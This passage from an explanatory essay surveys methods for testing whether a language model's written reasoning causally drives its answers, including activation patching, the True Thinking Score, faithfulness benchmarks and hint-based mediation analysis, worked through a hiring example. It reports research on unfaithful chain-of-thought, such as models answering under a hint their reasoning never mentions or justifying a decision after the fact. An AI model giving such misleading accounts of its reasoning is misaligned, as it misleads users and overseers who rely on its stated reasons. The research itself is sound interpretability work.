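Patching the question this way comes close to testing for prior influence, which text edits test poorly. The hiring researcher could similarly replace the activations for "team of ten" in A's CV while keeping the written reasons fixed. If the recommendation changed, the CV would be affecting it through something other than the wording of the reasons.

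Kudo and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was faithful in their setting, whereas Kang and colleagues found a mixture of real calculation and justification after the fact. The results don't conflict, because Kudo and colleagues chose problems that should require written steps, while Kang and colleagues deliberately chose a task the model might manage without them. A choice between two job candidates is probably more like the addition task.

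### Whether patching is surgical

Patching avoids changing the words, but a single activation can carry many features. The activation at "ten" might encode the number, the topic of leadership, the confident tone and a preference for A that the model has already formed. Replacing it changes all of them. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they can't fully rule out noise from the intervention.

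Researchers can try to change only some of a model's features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that switching off selected features while a model was reasoning affected its predictions much more than most of the control conditions did. This helps to show that the effect was specific to the selected features, but a feature that looks like "leadership" to a researcher may also carry other information that the model uses.

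#### Activations the model would not produce

Changing part of an activation can also create a combination that never occurs naturally, the internal counterpart of off-policy text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind produces such points for almost any shape of natural range, and they measured shifts away from that range with three common methods.

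Copying a whole activation from another run avoids this problem, because the model did produce that activation. But the activations at neighbouring positions still come from the original text, so the combination may be one the model has never produced.

Some of these shifts are harmless because the later layers don't respond to them. Others produce the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units becomes active. Natural inputs from class A always activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. When they patch two inputs from class B by adding the average difference between the classes, the network assigns both to class A, but one of them activates only the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the output would think she had found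 the network's usual mechanism.

#### The reply of those who use patching

One defence is to measure how unusual the patched activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and concludes that they stayed within the natural range. But the 5th to 95th percentiles for natural pairs were 0.997 to 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's stronger argument is that interventions at different positions shifted the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the effect being studied, which general disruption wouldn't explain.

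Software can make such checks routine. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for studying reward models, flags patched activations that lie far from the normal ones. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if the effect is larger. This warning is sensible, but a large effect may also come by a normal route, so the label doesn't show whether the patch used an abnormal one.

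Grant and colleagues still think patching can work in many practical projects, given a large enough set of test interventions. They also found a training method that keeps patched activations closer to the natural range without making the interventions less accurate. They say this lowers the risk of abnormal routes but doesn't remove it. Whether a shift does harm also depends on the claim. A shift may not matter for a claim that an activation can influence the recommendation, but it matters a great deal for a claim about how the model normally reaches that recommendation.

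*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with other tests, such as removing the activation, patching unrelated activations and repeating the experiment on new prompts. The hiring researcher could also compare the patch with a text edit. The two methods have different weaknesses, so if both lower A's share of the recommendations by a similar amount, neither weakness is likely to explain the whole result. But both methods might still change some other feature along with the reason.

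## Drawing conclusions from a changed or unchanged answer

The hiring researcher now has three figures to compare: how often the model recommends A after the original text, after the control edit and after the edit. The edit makes the same accompanying changes as the control edit and also replaces the reason about the team. Here are three possible sets of invented results:

| The recommendation changes under | Original | Control edit | Edit |
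|---|---|---|---|
| The edit only | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% | 80% |

### Reading the three results

If the edit changes the recommendation and the control edit doesn't, the accompanying changes that the control edit also made can't explain the 30-point drop, so the words made a difference. To conclude that their content made the difference, the researcher has to assume that she controlled every other important feature and that other sentences giving the same two reasons would have similar effects. She can check the second assumption by testing more sentences. To conclude that A's experience had already influenced the model before it wrote the sentence, she would have to assume that the sentence reports that influence. Her results can't support that assumption, because the CVs were the same in all three versions.

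If both edits lower A's share to 50%, the accompanying changes account for the whole drop, and there is no sign that the reason's content mattered. But the reason may have mattered in the original wording and stopped mattering once she shortened the sentence, so she still needs the fourth text of the factorial design. She should also reread the control edit to check that it kept the reason intact. Changing "has led a team" to "has worked with a team", for example, would have weakened it.

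If neither edit changes the recommendation, she has found no effect of the words or their content in this context. If the model makes the recommendation in 80% of runs with each version, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±8 points with 200 runs per version and ±2.5 points with 2,000. With 200 runs, she could easily miss an effect of 5 points, so she should report the interval instead of saying that the reason had no effect. Even if the sentence had no effect, the consideration behind it could still have determined the recommendation.

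To test whether the reason mattered, she should compare the edit with the control edit, rather than check whether each one's change from the original is statistically significant. Suppose the shares are 70% for the original, 62% for the control edit and 58% for the edit, with 200 runs each. The edit's 12-point drop is significant (the interval is about 3 to 21 points) and the control edit's 8-point drop is not (−1 to 17), so sorting by significance would put these results in the first row of the table. But the two edited versions differ by only 4 points, with an interval from about −6 to 14, so she has little evidence that the reason mattered.

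### Why an unchanged answer doesn't clear a reason

A second reason can hide the effect of the first, just as a repeated mention can. Suppose the post requires both a licence and leadership experience, only A has either, and either is enough to decide the choice. If the model writes down both reasons, removing either one does not change the answer because the other still favours A.

Woodward's *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry* describes this as one cause masking another, and recommends removing or inactivating the masking cause and testing the other again. Here, the researcher would take the licence out of every version and repeat the experiment. If the recommendation now depends on the team, she has learned that the team can settle it when the licence is missing. She still doesn't know whether the team settled it in the original, where the licence might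 have done so instead. The masking cause may also lie outside the reasoning text, such as in A's CV or in what the model has already computed from it, so editing the text won't remove it.

The model may also write the deleted reason again later, as happened in the work on resilience, so the experimenter has to read the continuations as well as count the recommendations.

Two effects of the same reason can cancel. In Woodward's simplest example, one variable affects another directly, with strength a, and through a third variable, in two steps with strengths c and b. The total effect is a + bc. Suppose the sentence about the team raises A's share by 15 points because the model values the experience, and lowers it by 15 points because the model infers that A will want a high salary. Then a is 15, bc is −15 and the total is zero. A researcher could separate the two effects by stating the same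 salary for both candidates in every version, which should stop the inference about pay from varying.

The effect of replacing the reason can also cancel out the effect of the accompanying changes. Suppose A's share is 80% with the original, 60% with the control edit and 80% with the edit. If she had run only the original and the edit, she would have seen no change. The control edit shows that the accompanying changes lowered A's share by 20 points and that replacing the reason then raised it by 20. The reason about the team made the model less likely to choose A than its replacement did.

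### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on backup reasons. They object that most tests alter one step and leave the rest of the reasoning intact. Such tests miss a step that confirms what earlier steps already established. To compute their True Thinking Score (TTS), they therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them damaged.

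Let s be the step, C the steps before it, and y* the answer that the model gives after its complete reasoning. The researchers make altered versions, s′ and C′, by adding small random amounts to the numbers in the text. After each combination, they append "The final result is" and record the probability of y*. The score is

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

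The first difference is large if the answer needs the step even though the earlier steps are intact. The second is large if the step can lead to the answer when the earlier steps are damaged. These invented probabilities show how the score works:

| | C, s | C, s′ | C′, s | C′, s′ | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step and the earlier steps are both needed | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.4 |
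| The step does nothing | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

An ordinary edit would find no effect in the second row.

Zhao and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Steps from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen 2.5 scored about 0.03 on average on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Even steps in which a model rechecks its work often had almost no effect. About 12% of these scored below 0.005 for the Qwen-based model and 21% for Nemotron, the smallest of the three.

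The paper's abstract cites the 2.3% figure as evidence that few steps drive the answer. But a step that passes only one of the two tests can't score above 0.5, however decisive it is. A threshold of 0.7 therefore excludes every pure backup, the kind of step the score was meant to detect. The 6.4% figure is fairer, though the average score of 0.03 still suggests that most steps did little in either test.

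The models' activations provide some evidence that the score picks up a real difference. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations of altered steps that the model had been ignoring. On problems from AMC, another competition, this made the Qwen-based model's correct answer wrong in 55% of cases at the most effective layer, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. For the Llama-based model, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%.

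The score accounts for backups only if they are in the earlier steps. The question stays intact throughout, so if the model can work out the answer from the question alone, every step may score low. The model also has to answer immediately, so later steps can't act as backups, and the score doesn't include any effect a step has by prompting a later calculation. In the hiring case, A's CV would be a backup that the score doesn't account for.

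Damaging all the earlier steps also makes the tested step fit badly with its surroundings, and Kang and colleagues found that a model may rely less on a number that doesn't fit. Like taking out the licence, the second test shows what a step can do when the others fail, which isn't necessarily what it did in the original run. Zhao and colleagues call their method approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways.

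### From a tendency to one answer

An employer who has received one recommendation may want to know whether the passage about the team was the reason for it. Suppose the model recommends A in 90% of runs with the passage and 30% without it. Imagine 100 runs with the passage, each paired with what the same run would have produced without it. At least 60 of the 90 recommendations of A depended on the passage, because the model would have recommended A in only 30 runs without it. At most 70 did, because the model would have recommended B in only 70 runs without it.

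The probability that this recommendation depended on the passage is between 67% and 78%. For smaller effects, the range is less informative. If the shares are 80% and 62%, between 18 and 38 of every 80 recommendations depended on the passage, or about 23% to 48%. More runs would make the two shares more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

Repeating the original run without the passage, using the same random numbers, may not show whether the passage changed the answer, because the result can depend on an arbitrary detail of the software. Suppose the answer is a single word, and A has a probability of 90% with the passage and 30% without it. Two programs can both sample correctly from these probabilities and still give different results when the random number, between 0 and 1, is 0.2. One program chooses A whenever the number is below A's probability, so it chooses A in both runs, and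 the passage made no difference. The other chooses A if the number is above 0.1 with the passage or above 0.7 without it, so it chooses A with the passage and B without it.

If the software always picks the most probable token, as it did in the experiments on the True Thinking Score, the answer doesn't depend on a random number, so the researcher can find out what the model would have answered with a particular replacement. But she still can't equate "the answer would have been different" with "this reason caused the answer", because a backup reason can keep the answer the same after the replacement even if the original reason alone produced it before.

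### What carries over from psychology

Psychologists seldom have even a probability for one individual, and their averages can hide opposite effects in different groups. In Woodward's example, an operation to clear the carotid artery appeared to reduce the risk of stroke in high-risk patients and increase it in low-risk ones.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a study of more than 830 laypeople and social psychologists found that both groups typically assume a group-level finding represents most of the participants. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue that psychologists who want to understand individual people's minds should explain individual responses, not averages.

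Eronen raises the problems of fat-handed interventions and group findings again in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (2020), along with a third, measurement. A psychologist might try to change negative thoughts to find out whether they cause anxiety, and could correct for a fat-handed intervention by measuring what else it changed. But psychological measurement is unreliable, so nobody can say with confidence how fat-handed the intervention was.

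Fat-handedness clearly carries over to language models, but the measurement problem does so only in part. A researcher can see exactly which tokens she changed and count the words, which no psychologist can do with thoughts. But she can't see what the model inferred from the new sentence, and tools such as placebo questions and probes can miss some of those inferences.

Researchers can rerun a model on the same transcript, so drawing conclusions about individual cases is a less serious problem than in psychology. But rerunning doesn't establish what caused the answer in a single run, and researchers still can't tell from an average over 20 job applications what will happen in the twenty-first.

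#### Woodward's more hopeful view

Woodward accepts that experiments often leave the cause unclear. He borrows other researchers' imaginary example of a court in Riverside, California, that sends postcards to people summoned for jury duty. Half get an ordinary reminder and half get a warning about fines and imprisonment, and more of those who were warned turn up. The experimenters conclude that warnings work. But the warning has no effect in neighbouring Orange County, or in Riverside when they repeat the experiment without the court's official seal.

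The first experiment may have correctly measured the effect of that postcard, but it was a mistake to credit the effect to the warning, because the effect may also have depended on the seal. A researcher who replaces a passage of reasoning and credits the result to one reason in it makes the same mistake.

Woodward recommends combining evidence from methods with different weaknesses and checking whether a result holds when the likely sources of error change. For example, studies had linked smoking in pregnancy to both low birth weight and children's conduct problems. Smoking was much more closely associated with social disadvantage for British children born in 2000–1 than for those born in 1958. The link with birth weight stayed about the same, but the link with conduct problems grew stronger, which suggests that disadvantage explains at least part of the link with conduct problems.

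The hiring researcher could check whether replacing a sentence, resampling it and changing an entry in a form all affect the answer in the same way. But if all three edits also remove a phrase such as "the stronger choice", their agreement is weak evidence about the stated reason, because removing the phrase could explain the shared result.

This doesn't fully answer Eronen. Woodward mostly discusses environmental causes of mental illness and treatments such as drugs, which researchers can change and measure more easily than thoughts. Text edits fall somewhere in between, because researchers can control the words as easily as a dose of medicine but have less control over what the words mean to the model.

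### Testing the method on known causes

Woodward also recommends calibration, which means checking whether a method recovers causal relations that researchers already know from other evidence. The hiring researcher could add the rule "Recommend whoever has led a team" to the prompt in some runs and "Ignore leadership and recommend whoever speaks better French" in others. Her editing test should show a larger effect of team leadership under the first rule than under the second.

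Even in this check, an unchanged answer could mean either that the test failed or that the edited sentence was unnecessary. The first rule should make leadership determine the recommendation, but the model can read about it in A's CV and may not need the sentence in the reasoning text. To have a known cause in the text, she would need a decisive fact that appears nowhere else, such as a test score that she randomly sets to 3 or 9 in the reasoning. That would be a better check on the method, though a model might discount a score that isn't in the prompt.

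#### A benchmark for faithfulness measures

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did a similar calibration in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They altered a model in two ways, so that both versions should give the same answer but for different reasons. For example, if one version is told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, both should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

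A good measure of faithfulness should score the faithful explanation in a pair higher than the unfaithful one. Each pair counts as 1 point if the measure ranks it correctly, half a point if the scores tie and 0 if the ranking is wrong. The measure's diagnosticity is the average over all pairs, and random scores would give 50%.

The benchmark has four tasks. Besides checking facts, the models complete analogies between cities and countries, count the objects of a certain type in a list, and answer questions that require several facts. These are the results for the four tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced, with Qwen 2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it:

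| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 82.8% / 89.3% | 56.1% / 81.0% | 63.0% / 84.3% | 68.2% / 58.5% |
| Truncation | 75.6% / 83.8% | 53.4% / 85.9% | 56.6% / 72.4% | 46.8% / 43.5% |
| Mistakes | 53.4% / 42.7% | 59.0% / 63.9% | 61.4% / 57.9% | 54.2% / 40.2% |
| Paraphrase | 55.6% / 52.5% | 53.5% / 43.0% | 42.5% / 38.5% | 44.8% / 52.5% |

Filler did best overall and was the only measure that beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Paraphrasing and inserting mistakes, two common tests, often did no better than chance.

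The scores in the table are based on changes in the probability of the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, the filler test's score fell from 82.8% to 50.0% on facts with Qwen. A researcher who checks only whether the recommendation changed can therefore discard nearly all of her evidence.

Unnatural text also affected the results. The truncation test kept the first third of an explanation's characters, so it often stopped mid-sentence. When Zaman and Srivastava made the shortened explanations grammatical, the gap between the two models narrowed on three tasks and widened on analogies. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how each model handled broken sentences.

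#### What the benchmark tests

The success of filler is less impressive than it looks. Its score is the probability of the answer with the explanation minus the probability with dots in its place. If two explanations have the same length and lead to the same answer, the dots are identical, so the second term cancels and the ranking depends only on which explanation makes the answer more probable.

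In the main experiments, the researchers changed the model's knowledge only by putting the new fact in the prompt, so the unfaithful explanation contradicts the prompt. The filler test may succeed mainly because a model is more confident after an explanation that agrees with what it has been told. That is useful for spotting contradictions, but the hiring researcher has a different problem, because both candidates' CVs may agree with reasons that had no influence on the model's decision.

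The known causes may also not have been in place. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each altered model than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for facts, but true for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, perhaps because the new information conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore consider the analogy results unreliable. Even when the faithful explanation is more predictable, the new fact may not have produced the answer.

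They also tried MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. This made the alterations more reliable for analogies and counting but cut their success by nearly half for facts. Weight changes can also affect other knowledge. A change meant to make the model treat Lyon as the capital of France might also alter what it associates with Paris. If so, the researchers have changed more than the known cause, and the benchmark's own intervention is fat-handed.

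### When the measures disagree

In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared three measures of faithfulness on the same reasoning texts. They gave small Llama and Gemma models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor preferred it. Under one common measure, a text is unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. By this measure, at least 80% of the texts were unfaithful.

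Zaman and Srivastava applied two other measures to the texts that had failed. The first replaced the reasoning with dots. This changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B with the professor hint, and the texts where it did counted as faithful. The other measure, unlearning, trains the model to make one reasoning step less probable and checks whether the answer it gives without reasoning changes. A text counts as faithful if this happens for any of its steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way passed.

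These results aren't contradictory, because a text can omit the hint and still affect the answer.

#### More samples and missing reasons

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of the texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. As evidence, they sampled many texts for each question and estimated how often at least one in a group of k mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the estimate reached nearly 90% for Gemma in groups of 16. With two less conversational hints, larger groups made little difference.

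If each text independently has a probability p of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of k texts does is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with k unless p is 0 or 1. If p is 13%, it reaches about 89% for 16 texts. The rate can therefore rise even for genuinely unfaithful models, where they expected it to stay flat. A rising rate shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, not that the other 87% of texts, including perhaps the one an employer received, were accurate but incomplete.

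#### Separating the prompt from the text

Their mediation analysis comes closer to testing the consideration behind the words. They combined each prompt, with or without the hint, with reasoning text written under the other prompt. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and reasoning text c, with the subscript h marking the versions produced with the hint. For each question, they calculated

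- direct effect: p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect: p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

and averaged the results. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while the text stays the same. The indirect effect comes from using the text written under the hint while the prompt stays the same. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and task, even though the texts never mentioned the hint.

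The hiring researcher could do the same with two versions of A's CV, one mentioning the team and one not. A direct effect would mean that the experience can influence the recommendation even when the written reasons stay the same.

The indirect effect is harder to interpret because a text written under the hint may state the hinted answer. The model could then simply copy that answer, as in Garcia's experiments, unless the researcher first removes such statements from both texts.

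#### Side effects of unlearning

The unlearning measure is one of the few cases where we can see how fat-handed an intervention was, because Zaman and Srivastava report two checks on it. For Gemma-3-4B, unlearning lowered the probability of the target step by an average of 13% to 31%, so it only partly removed the step. It also changed the model's answers to between 1.5% and 7.5% of other questions.

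A text passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so these side effects add up across steps. Suppose unlearning a step changes an answer by accident 7.5% of the time, the highest rate for Gemma, and a text has five steps. If the accidents are independent, about 32% of texts would pass even if none of their steps mattered. In the condition with that rate, 33.6% of Gemma's texts passed.

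For Llama-3.2-3B on the same task and hint, unlearning changed only 2.4% of other answers. The same calculation gives about 11%, but 65.1% of Llama's texts passed. Accidental changes could explain nearly all of Gemma's result, but at a rate of 2.4% they can't easily explain Llama's.
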